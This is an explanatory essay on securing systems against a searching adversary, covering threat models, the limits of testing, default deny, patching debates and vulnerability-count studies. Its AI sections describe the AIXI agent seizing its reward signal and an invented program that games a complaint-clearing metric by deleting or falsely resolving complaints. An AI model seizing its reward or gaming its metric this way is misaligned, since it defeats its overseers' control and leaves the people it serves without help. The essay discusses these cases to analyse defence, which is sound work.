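# Listing exploits, proving safety and layering defences: how to secure a system against a hostile optimiser

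## What it means to secure a system against an adversary that searches

Computer security is the part of engineering that deals with deliberate attack. Most engineers ask how to make a system work. A security engineer also has to ask how somebody with a motive and plenty of time could make it fail, then decide how much of that to prevent and by what means. Researchers have long disagreed about the means, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can find flaws in software have made the disagreement more pressing.

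### Exploits, lists and threat models

Suppose the owner of an office building tries to keep strangers out at night by fitting a lock to every door she finds. A burglar could still climb through a loose skylight, hide in a cupboard until closing time, or persuade a trusting receptionist to let him in by claiming to be the heating engineer. Each of these is an exploit, a particular way of making a system do what its designers meant to prevent. The loose skylight and the trusting receptionist are vulnerabilities. Fred Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, defines a vulnerability as an unintended aspect of a system's design, implementation or configuration.

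Software also has ways in that its designers overlooked. A program may reserve a stretch of memory for whatever the user types. If the programmer forgot to check the length, a long enough input runs past the end of that stretch. If the neighbouring memory holds instructions for the machine, an attacker can overwrite them with his own.

The owner with her notebook is practising exploit enumeration, which means defending a system by listing known or imagined exploits and blocking each one. Whether she was wise to rely on it depends partly on which attackers she expects. A threat model is a statement of what the defender assumes the attacker knows, wants and can do. For example, "thieves on foot, at night, with no help from inside" is a threat model that leaves out the cleaner who has a key. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for people who write Internet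 standards, uses the term more narrowly, for the attacker's assumed capabilities alone.

Threat models take different forms. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets Web standards, asks standards writers to draw a diagram of the system, list the threats to its parts and record a response to each, which may simply be to accept the threat. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes standards for logging in to online services, instead defined very broad powers for the attacker and assumed that attackers would use them to devise their own attacks. A list of threats includes only those its writers thought of. Defending against a list of powers is harder, because the defender must cope with anything those powers allow, and the defence can still fail if the real attacker has a power that nobody wrote down.

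The adversary that matters most here is the hostile optimiser, a human or machine that searches over possible actions for those that defeat the defence. The OpenID assumption already describes one. A burglar who spends a month watching a building fits the description much better than one who tries the front door and goes home. Cryptographers, who design codes and the protocols that use them, assume an attacker close to the strongest possible. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* says modern cryptography assumes that the attacker has limited computing power but is "an omnipotent programmer", who will find an algorithm that breaks the system if one exists. No real attacker is that good, but the assumption is useful because it spares the defender from having to guess how clever the attacker will be.

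### Accident and intent

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidental faults, from security, which concerns faults that someone looks for and chooses. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier contrasts Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors and mistakes, with Satan's computer, which is in the hands of an intelligent and malicious adversary who wants things to fail in the worst way at the worst time. He took the second image from Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about protocols that must work over a network the enemy controls.

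An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks by running many valves. If the rate is once in ten thousand operations, two valves in line whose failures are independent will both stick on the same operation about once in a hundred million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). Publishing the rate doesn't change how the valves behave. Attacks have no stable rate of this kind, because how often an exploit occurs depends on who knows about it and what they stand to gain.

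Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out small sums while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted personal identification number (PIN) on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, type his own PIN, and withdraw the other person's money. He taught others the trick. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity pushed the bank into checking every withdrawal online.

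Ordinary wear would almost never change one customer's account number into another's while leaving the rest of the card readable. A safety engineer working from records of damaged cards could reasonably have estimated the frequency of this failure at about zero. That estimate would have been right until one man found the failure. After that it was useless, even though the cash machines had not changed.

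The two subjects overlap. The same programming error may crash a system by chance or let a thief in, and Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help people program Murphy's. But a probability measured under accidental conditions does not hold when an opponent chooses the conditions.

### One counterexample is enough

Write A for the set of all actions open to the attacker: every message he could send, every card he could encode, every story he could tell at reception. The threat model fixes A. A defender who calls the system secure then makes a claim about the whole of it:

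for every action a in A, a does no harm.

The attacker's position is that this claim is false because at least one a in A does harm, and he can prove it by carrying out one such action. The defender's claim must hold even for actions that nobody on her side has thought of. She must first find a design for which it is true, so her full problem has the form "there is a design d such that, for every a in A, d withstands a". A bridge engineer also looks for one design that will stand, but mostly against loads and winds whose statistics he can look up.

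Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter system in which customers bought a token at a shop and carried the credit home to the meter. The designers correctly protected the value on the token against tampering, but they left the tariff code unprotected. People could therefore produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

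Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the popular version of the asymmetry, that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. He argues that it sorts systems into secure and insecure, and since no sizeable system is wholly free of vulnerabilities, all of them count as insecure. He is right that this is a poor guide to practice, because exploits vary greatly in how much effort they take, and one that gets an attacker into a system may not reach anything valuable. The logical point still holds, because it concerns what would make the claim "no harmful action exists" true or false. It does not determine who wins or how much a defender should spend.

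Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that watching a system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He notes that "secure" can mean either that harm will not happen or that it cannot. The second guarantees the first, but the first does not guarantee the second. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that nobody could guess the password, or even that nobody will guess it next week.

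Herley concludes that if nobody can ever observe that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim "without this precaution you are not secure" either, since the refutation would be a secure system that lacks the precaution. New attacks can therefore justify adding a precaution, but no evidence can justify removing one. So a defender who worries about every possible action may collect many measures and be unable to tell which ones matter.

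### What testing can and cannot establish

People usually gain confidence in a program by running it on many inputs and checking the results. In *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the standard account of why this is not enough. His university had a machine that multiplied two numbers of 27 binary digits each, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. The machine could do 2¹⁴ per second, so trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years.

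If the circuit gets just one of those products wrong, a full year of testing has about one chance in 30,000 of finding the error. Faster hardware does not make exhaustive testing practical, because the number of cases has grown too. A modern multiplier that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ cases, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

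Dijkstra's maxim is slightly too strong as a general law. If a program has few inputs, one can test them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the maxim, adds that tests prove a program correct for the inputs actually tested. They don't show whether it is correct for the others, which for most programs are nearly all of the possible inputs.

How much that matters depends on whether anyone is searching for errors. Over its whole life Dijkstra's machine would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications, so one wrong product in 2⁵⁴ might never come up by accident. (Dijkstra wanted every product right for a different reason. Programmers reason about variables rather than particular values, which works only if the multiplier is correct for all values.) An attacker who can choose the numbers and knows which pair goes wrong will supply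 that pair every time. Tests that imitate normal use are weakest against such an attacker, because they sample the inputs that honest people send.

This sort of checking can fail even on very small systems. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two parties, usually called Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity over a network. Its core is three messages. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice returns Bob's number, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice, because nobody else could have read it.

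Gavin Lowe found the flaw. Suppose Alice opens a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her first message for Bob and passes it on. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie. Charlie can now convince Bob that he is Alice. The attack breaks no encryption, and Alice and Bob both follow the rules. Trials among honest users would have passed every time. The repair is to name the parties explicitly in the messages. Anderson and Needham record that the flaw took seventeen years to come to light.

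### Proofs and layers

Another recurring idea in the argument over what to do starts from a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a system may or must do. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay on proof as a security tool, gives the example of an Internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the exact sum for every request, or only that every output be positive.

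Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a system, as modelled, meets its formal specification in every case. The proof is based on the structure of the program, as Dijkstra wanted, so it can cover more inputs than anyone could run. It must also start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, as Herley points out.

Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. In the office building these might be a lock on the door, a guard in the corridor and a safe bolted to the floor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts people and operations as barriers, as well as technology, in a definition reproduced in ASPR's *Appendix B*.

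### Why the question arises for AI

AI matters here in two ways. The first is that an AI system may attack other systems, whether or not a person has told it to. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* points to the recent use of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to find new vulnerabilities in widely used software, and raises the possibility that more capable systems will find old ones that human hackers missed. The essay only mentions the case. Still, if a flaw like Needham and Schroeder's can go unnoticed for seventeen years partly because few people look hard, then search that takes little effort and can run continuously should help both defenders and attackers find such flaws sooner.

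An AI system may also search for ways round its own restrictions, and it starts with authorised access to the system being defended. The clearest example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that chooses its actions to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to teach the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because the agent is defined to maximise reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power and cannot be built, so the example is not evidence about any existing product, but it shows that a search can work against a defence without anyone intending harm. An optimiser should therefore be called "hostile" only in the sense that its search works against a defence, with no implication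 of malice. People disagree about how far designers should treat real AI systems as adversaries of this kind.

People who take the problem seriously hold four main positions. Some would try to find flaws before the attacker does, and block or fix them as they come to light. Others would prove that the design rules out whole classes of attack if the proof's assumptions hold. Safety engineers tend to favour layering the defences, because they expect every layer to fail sometimes and aim to keep the failures from coinciding. Some AI researchers think that none of these methods can be relied on against a sufficiently capable optimiser, and that the first task is to avoid creating the adversary.

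## Why a list of known attacks does not secure a system

The United States Air Force produced an early and full case against defending a computer by blocking known attacks. In the early 1970s it wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Its advisers estimated that the alternatives, such as separate computers or top clearances for everyone, would cost about $100 million a year. But on a shared machine, somebody cleared only for routine data might run his own programs alongside top secret files. Only the operating system, the master program that keeps users' work apart, could stop him from reading them.

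### Penetrate and patch

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel of specialists. The panel found that designers of commercial systems had assumed users would make mistakes but would not attack, so their controls did little more than contain accidents. The panel was worried about malicious users who have legitimate access and write programs to get more. It called patching known faults "futile" against such users unless the system also got a better technical foundation.

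The panel had evidence from a large system that its user and manufacturer tried to repair after a successful penetration exercise. They made more than 250 changes, and the repairs and testing took 10 to 15 man-years. A second exercise then broke the repaired system in less than one man-week. The repair effort had therefore used at least 500 times as much labour as the second exercise.

The panel estimated that one competent person could break into an ordinary system in a month or less for under $3,000. Repairing all the known flaws would cost the owner about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000, mainly because finding a remaining flaw would take up to three months. Rebuilding selected parts would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million and raise the attacker's cost to $100,000 or more. For a complete redesign, which would cost $10 million, the panel wrote "blocked" instead of a figure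 for the attacker. The panel's estimates for existing systems drew on experience of breaking into them, but "blocked" was a forecast about an unbuilt system that the panel was recommending to the Air Force.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) attributes the small effect of the 250 repairs to the way operating systems worked. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted the restriction whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf. Every part of the operating system could therefore reach everything, so every part had to be correct. Operating systems ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and fixing one routine left the attacker all the others. Attackers had already broken into systems whose owners had fixed every known bug and therefore called them secure.

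Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), then tested the best system they could find, Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell. Security was among its original goals, but *Multics Security Evaluation* reports exploitable flaws in its hardware, software and operating procedures. Karger and Schell judged Multics much better designed than its rivals and a good base for a secure system, but not secure as it stood. Like Anderson's panel, they used Dijkstra's point about testing to argue against relying on a "tiger team", a group hired to break in. Anderson added that the result depends heavily on who is on the team. At the time of writing, no known team had failed to break in.

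Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues, including Schell, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered every reported and verified hole that MIT had not yet fixed. Such a list is useful for maintenance, but it could not include holes that nobody had reported, and Karger and Schell had shown that an attacker can also create holes. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall planting a trap door, a hidden way in, on the MIT machine where Multics was under development. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have armed it. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. Although their published report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error message.

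### Permission instead of exclusion

Karger and Schell also praised Multics for its access controls. Older controls relied on anticipating every kind of access a user might attempt, which made security "a battle of wits". Multics gave each block of stored information a list of the people who could read, change or run it, and refused everyone else, however ingenious their requests.

Saltzer (1974) drew five design principles from the way Multics controlled sharing. The next year, he and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that designers should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, and credited the suggestion to Edward Glaser. The paper has become the standard reference for this principle. Practitioners now call it default deny, which means permitting only the actions on an approved list instead of forbidding those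 on a list of bad ones.

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions to lists of prohibitions because mistakes in them are easier to notice. A designer who leaves a legitimate action off a list of permissions will soon hear about it from a user who was refused. If she leaves a harmful action off a list of prohibitions, the system still works for legitimate users, and an attacker who exploits the omission has no reason to report it.

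Marcus Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, applied the same reasoning to the Internet. He had built some of the early firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the outside world. The first administrators to connect their networks typically blocked three services with a bad reputation and let everything else through. That was tolerable when there were about 15 well-known ways in and a person could think about each. By the time Ranum wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. He called cataloguing the viruses "enumerating badness" and argued that it was enough to track the legitimate programs.

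Ranum's comparison is slightly uneven in two ways. One company can maintain a list of viruses for millions of customers, whereas each owner needs her own list of wanted programs. Also, many of the 75,000 viruses rely on the same weakness, which is that the computer will run whatever program arrives. But this second point supports Ranum's argument, because a single rule about what may run can block a great many viruses, including ones that nobody has written yet.

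Ranum had tried the approach. A client with a banking website wanted equipment that would recognise known attacks and divert them. He persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert all other requests, and he reports that the site held up well. He had also written a program that searched a firewall's logs for signs of trouble. The first version looked for patterns he knew were bad. The second discarded the entries he knew were uninteresting and showed him the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

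He was equally critical of "penetrate and patch", the cycle of finding a flaw, fixing it and looking for the next. He argued that if it worked, Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser would have run out of security bugs after ten years of people finding two or three a month. In *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), a column in the system administrators' magazine *;login:*, he had welcomed software that updates itself, but conceded that it would only make patching faster and give the cycle more legitimacy.

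### The argument in four steps

These writers had different systems in mind, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. The attacker can choose from far more actions than any defender can write down.
2. He does not choose at random. He finds out what the defender has blocked, if only by trying it, and picks from what is left.
3. When the defender discovers his attack and blocks it, he goes back to searching. A patch ends the search only if it removes the last harmful action that he is able to find.
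4. A searcher with more skill, time or computing power finds rarer flaws. A defence that stopped every attacker last year may fail this year although nobody has changed the system.

A simple calculation shows how hard the first step is for a defender. Suppose there are 1,000 independent routes into a system and she closes each with probability 99.9%. The chance that none is open is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Multiplying the probabilities works against her because an attacker needs only one open route, whereas it helped the engineer with the two valves described earlier because both had to stick before anything went wrong. To be 99% sure that no route is open, she would have to close each with probability 99.999%, which means cutting her failure rate a hundredfold. If she stays at 99.9% and the system grows to 10,000 routes, the chance that none is open falls to about 1 in 22,000.

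The 37% figure depends on the routes being independent. If one oversight, which happens once in a thousand projects, opened all 1,000 routes together and nothing else ever opened any, each route would still be closed with probability 99.9%, but the chance that none is open would also be 99.9%. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 37% illustrates how small chances of failure can add up and is not an estimate for any actual product. The calculation also counts every open route, including those nobody has found.

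A machine that makes many attempts can find flaws that people would probably miss. If a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A machine that makes ten million independent attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, which is more than 99.99%. The owner could reasonably have ignored the flaw when only people were looking for it.

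### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far, the attacks left unblocked have been ones the defender happened to miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a less accidental pattern that he named the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers forbid the action an optimiser ranks highest, it takes the highest-ranked action still allowed, which is often similar to the forbidden one and has most of the same bad consequences.

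Suppose a company tells a program to clear as many customer complaints as it can each day. The program can take five actions, which it ranks by the number cleared. (The figures are invented.)

| Action | Complaints cleared per day | Result for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all complaints | 1,000 | Nobody gets help |
| Mark all complaints "resolved" unread | 990 | Nobody gets help |
| Forward all complaints to a mailbox that nobody opens | 980 | Nobody gets help |
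| Send everyone a form letter and close the case | 900 | A few get help |
| Answer the complaints | 60 | Most get help |

The company notices the deletions and bans them. The program then marks everything "resolved", which lowers its score by 1% and still doesn't help the customers. The company must ban four actions before the program answers a complaint, and the number is that small only because the table has five rows. A real program would have hundreds of ways to avoid reading complaints.

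The bans do so little because the harm and the high score have the same cause. The top actions are fast because they skip the work, so a ban on one way of skipping it leaves the program free to use the others. Where harm and score are unrelated, a ban can work. If a delivery robot's quickest route crosses a flower bed, its owner can forbid the flower bed, and the robot will take a harmless path that is ten seconds slower. Yudkowsky's pattern is therefore a reason for caution about objectives that the optimiser can best achieve by doing something its designers would hate, but it does not show that every prohibition fails.

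A system will show this pattern if it ranks its actions and picks the highest-ranked one still available. It doesn't need malice to do so, just as AIXI doesn't need malice to seize its reward signal.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a newcomer, describes an alternative to listing more attacks. Someone with ordinary paranoia blocks the attacks she imagines, while someone with what Yudkowsky calls security mindset looks for a short argument, resting on few assumptions, for why the design is secure, and then worries about those assumptions.

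Suppose, for example, that a company keeps its users' passwords in a file, and someone there worries that a thief will copy it. With ordinary paranoia, she might hide the file in an unlikely place, restrict who can open it, and encrypt it with a key kept on another machine. Each measure blocks a theft she has imagined, but they all fail if a thief gets the file and the key in a way she hasn't imagined.

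Alternatively, the company can run each password through a hash function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, and store only the result. When a user logs in, the computer applies the function to what she typed and compares the result with the stored one. The company can then argue that if nobody can reverse the function or guess the passwords, stealing the file will not reveal them. This argument holds however the thief got the file, so it covers methods of theft that nobody has thought of, though it would still be sensible to guard the file.

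A short argument also makes its weak assumption easy to find, which here is that nobody can guess the passwords. Herley's six-letter lowercase password has about 309 million possible values (26⁶). A thief with the stolen file who can compute a billion hashes a second would try them all in under a third of a second. The company should therefore focus on longer passwords and a deliberately slow hash function, which would help much more than finding another place to hide the file.

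Anderson's panel had proposed such a design 45 years earlier. Instead of patches, it recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. If it meets all three requirements and the list is correct, a user's program cannot get data the user is not entitled to, whatever attack it tries.

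The panel could use the same requirements to judge a system insecure without looking for a particular exploit. It examined GCOS III, the operating system of a widely used Honeywell computer. GCOS suspended the hardware's memory checks while it acted for a user, so accesses bypassed the mechanism. If GCOS itself was counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The panel mentioned successful break-ins only when it discussed tampering. Patching every hole behind those break-ins would have fixed neither the bypass nor the excessive size.

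The argument still depends on assumptions, and the panel listed several behind the reference monitor. The system must correctly identify its users, guards must protect the building, and the hardware must work. The first assumption fails, for example, when a thief logs in with a colleague's password and so passes every check.

### What happened to buffer overflows

Defenders have been countering buffer overflows, the overlong inputs described earlier, for several decades. In the classic attack, the input contains the attacker's instructions. It also overwrites a nearby number, the return address, which determines where the processor goes when the current routine finishes. The processor then runs the attacker's instructions.

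Programmers fixed these errors one program at a time and kept making new ones, so system designers added general defences. Compilers placed a secret value beside the return address and made the program check that the value was unchanged before using the address. Processors and operating systems marked data as non-executable. Operating systems also loaded programs at random places in memory, so that an attacker would not know the address of the code they wanted to run.

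Each of these measures stopped attacks that had worked before, and attackers responded by looking for the nearest method that still worked. Since they could no longer run their own instructions, they strung together short fragments of the instructions already in the program. They used one flaw to learn where the program lay in memory and another to take control of it. Some turned to other memory errors, such as a program using memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker in without touching the secret value. The measures were worth having, because the newer attacks generally take more skill and more steps, but they blocked techniques for exploiting memory errors without removing the errors themselves.

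Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. Its programmers wrote it mostly in PL/I, which requires a maximum length for every string of characters. If a program copies in something longer, the compiled code cuts off the excess. In C, the language of most later operating systems, a string continues until the computer reaches a zero, so the programmer has to check the length. The Multics hardware also prevented programs from executing data, and it laid out memory so that an overflow would usually run into unused space instead of a return address. Karger and Schell say these measures made buffer overflows much less likely, but not impossible.

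Modern memory-safe languages go further by checking that each access falls inside the memory set aside for it and preventing a program from using memory it has given up. A programmer can still get a length wrong, but the program then stops with an error instead of letting an attacker take control. This works even if nobody knows the mistake exists. The protection covers only code that follows the language's rules, and most such languages let programmers switch the checks off in places. It also depends on the compiler being correct.

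Removing one class of flaw leaves the others in place. Multics had almost no buffer overflows, but Karger and Schell still broke into it, in one case because privileged routines did not properly check what users' programs passed to them. No programming language would have protected the British bank described earlier, because its cash machines worked exactly as designed.

### When a list is enough

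The argument against relying on a list of known attacks holds only if there are many harmful actions, the attacker can find them with the effort he is willing to spend, and no defence already blocks them as a class.

If a program contains five exploitable flaws and the repairs add none, the fifth repair secures it. Ranum's remark about Internet Explorer suggests a much larger number of flaws, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Microsoft kept adding features throughout those ten years, and new code brings new flaws. The browser may have had only a few flaws at any one time, with new ones replacing those Microsoft fixed. Finding out how many flaws real programs contain requires measurement.

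Whether the cost of finding the remaining flaws deters an attacker depends on what the attacker is after. The Air Force panel estimated that repairs raised the cost of an attack from $3,000 to $8,000, which might well deter a curious student but would not deter a foreign intelligence service. Better search tools also lower the cost, which is why the fourth step matters so much to people who expect machines to do the searching.

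Default deny removes the need to list every attack, because it forbids anything not explicitly permitted. In the complaints example, the company could permit only the fifth action and would not need to think of the other four. Default deny is only as good as the mechanism that enforces it, which has to check every action, as the Air Force panel required of its reference monitor. It also gets weaker as the permitted actions become more powerful. The panel thought it feasible to build a secure system on existing machines if users could only submit queries to a database and nobody had hidden a trap door in the underlying software. It saw no way to do so on those machines if users could write their own programs. Permission to program is a single entry on the list of allowed actions, but it allows everything that a program can do. Anderson warned that even users confined to queries could keep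 probing the system with nonsensical commands and unexpected interruptions.

Ranum's list of thirty programs has the same problem. Executives told him that a large company could never list all the software it relied on, and he replied that a chief technology officer who didn't know what the technology was doing should not hold the job. His reply addresses the work of making the list, but not the flaws in the programs on it. Internet Explorer would have been on most people's lists in 2005. An attacker who took over a permitted browser could read whatever it could read without installing a forbidden program, so even a company with a well-kept list had to wait for Microsoft's next patch.

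## The case for finding and fixing flaws one by one

Most organisations run software that they did not write and cannot redesign. They can still look for its flaws, or pay others to look, and install the fixes. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its systems and explain how they did it. In a bug bounty, a software maker pays outsiders for the flaws they report. A red team plays the attacker, as the Air Force's tiger teams did, and AI companies now use red teams on their models. Ranum thought most of this effort was wasted, but many of the people who do it replied that he had misunderstood what they learn from it.

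### What an attack can teach

One reply came from Errata Security, a firm that carried out such tests. Its *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) argues that a competent tester treats a single exploit as evidence about a whole class of flaws, and that the response should cover the class. If she guesses a user's password, the company should tighten its rules for all passwords and keep checking them. If she exploits a buffer overflow on one server, the company should turn on non-executable memory and random memory layout on every server.

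Testers also find mistakes in how the parts of a product work together. Different teams write the parts and often know each other's work only from documentation, so nobody may understand how the whole product behaves. Errata Security describes a security product that ran suspicious programs inside a simulated computer to see whether they did anything harmful. The simulation lacked proper checks, so an attacker who knew about it could use it to hide his program and tamper with the real machine. A thief revealed another mistake of this kind, the missing link between PIN and account number on the British bank's cards.

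Ranum wanted programmers to get things right the first time, but that advice is little use to programmers who don't know what counts as right. In 2008 Errata Security was still meeting programmers who did not believe that anyone could exploit a buffer overflow. A working attack is usually enough to convince them that the flaw is exploitable.

Daniel Miessler, another of Ranum's critics, accepted that patching leaves bad designs in place, but pointed out that administrators look after systems already in use, running software they did not write, and that the owner loses money if nobody patches the holes. Even the software's developers may be unable to start again. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, did much to develop Rust, a memory-safe language. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says that it still can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust would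 prevent only some kinds of flaw.

Even a plain list of known attacks can help protect machines until they are patched. Cruz (2005), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, agreed with Ranum about default deny but imagined developers who need two weeks to get a patch onto thousands of machines. If the attack has a pattern that no legitimate traffic shares, a filter for that pattern can protect the machines in the meantime, but the company may mistake the filter for the repair. Cruz also warned that people who hunt flaws for a living have little interest in seeing them disappear, which is a reason for caution when a testing firm defends testing.

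### Sparse or dense

This makes a good case that testing is useful, but whether it can ever make a system secure depends on how many flaws the system has. Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer, another security specialist, have asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fifty repairs would remove every flaw from a program with 50, but would leave an attacker 99.9% of the flaws in a program with 50,000.

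Many specialists have suspected that flaws are dense. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, gave a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of released commercial code, so a product with 30 million lines would have about 10,000.

Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Programming Satan's Computer*, argued that large numbers of hard-to-find flaws favour the attacker. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and the defender finds and repairs 1,000. An attacker with a hundredth of her resources would find about ten flaws in the unrepaired program. She repaired only a tenth of the total, so nine of those ten are probably still open and her work has barely hindered him.

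In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. If it is, people should find fewer flaws per month in a given release as it ages. He found no reliable decline in any of four operating system releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), each with between 39 and 111 recorded flaws. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 usable records, in a way he knew exaggerated the decline, people still took about two and a half years to find half the flaws.

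Rescorla went on to ask whether reporting a flaw does any good. When a researcher reports one, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers learn about the flaw and use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C. If she keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But if a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p, he exploits it in secret at some further cost S until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow as well. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

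p × (S + C) > C.

If the secret attacks cost a tenth as much as the public ones, p must be above 1/1.1, or about 91%. When flaws are dense, p is close to zero, because a criminal is unlikely to find the same one.

Rescorla's data were too weak to support this conclusion. A moderate decline could easily go unnoticed among a few dozen flaws spread over several years, and he acknowledged that the records were in bad shape. Whelan (2004), in *RE*, a message to another mailing list, compared him to a sailor who stops bailing because the water in the boat isn't going down. The comparison is fair for a product that keeps gaining new code, but Rescorla had tried to avoid this problem by studying fixed releases.

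The value of p was also in dispute. Another specialist said that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) called this an open question that needed more study. Rescorla's calculation applied only to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He accepted that research into new kinds, and into automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile. So even if his calculation was right, it doesn't refute Errata Security's argument, which is about learning from one attack how to stop many.

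### What happened in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tried again with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. The developers had also recorded every change, so Ozment and Schechter could trace each flaw to the release that introduced it.

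The study counted 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, as we would expect if repair was working. In the fitted model, an old flaw was reported every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. An estimated 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by then, which implies that there were about 129 originally and 42 were still to be found.

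The number of undiscovered flaws was falling, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws in a system that its developers had already audited extensively. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had reported a faster decline from less data. The 67.6% figure is uncertain because Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and only one fitted acceptably.

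A bigger difficulty is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would also have fallen if they had lost interest in old code. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged this, and suggested that the price of an undiscovered flaw might be a better measure of security than the rate of reports, because it would reflect how much work it takes to find one.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630 flaws. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both. The code that developers added showed no such trend, with few flaws in some releases and many in others. Both systems improved because people kept repairing old code, while programmers were not clearly making fewer mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that recent releases look cleaner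 than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws.

### Estimating what is left

A defender can estimate how many flaws remain, without waiting 22 years, by using capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams search the same program separately. The first finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 100, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 80 flaws are 40% of the total, which must be about 200:

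100 × 80 / 40 = 200.

Together the teams found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and real flaws differ enormously. The following invented program gives the two teams exactly the same results:

| | Flaws in the program | First team finds | Second team finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 80 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
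| Hard flaws | 320 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
| All flaws | 400 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

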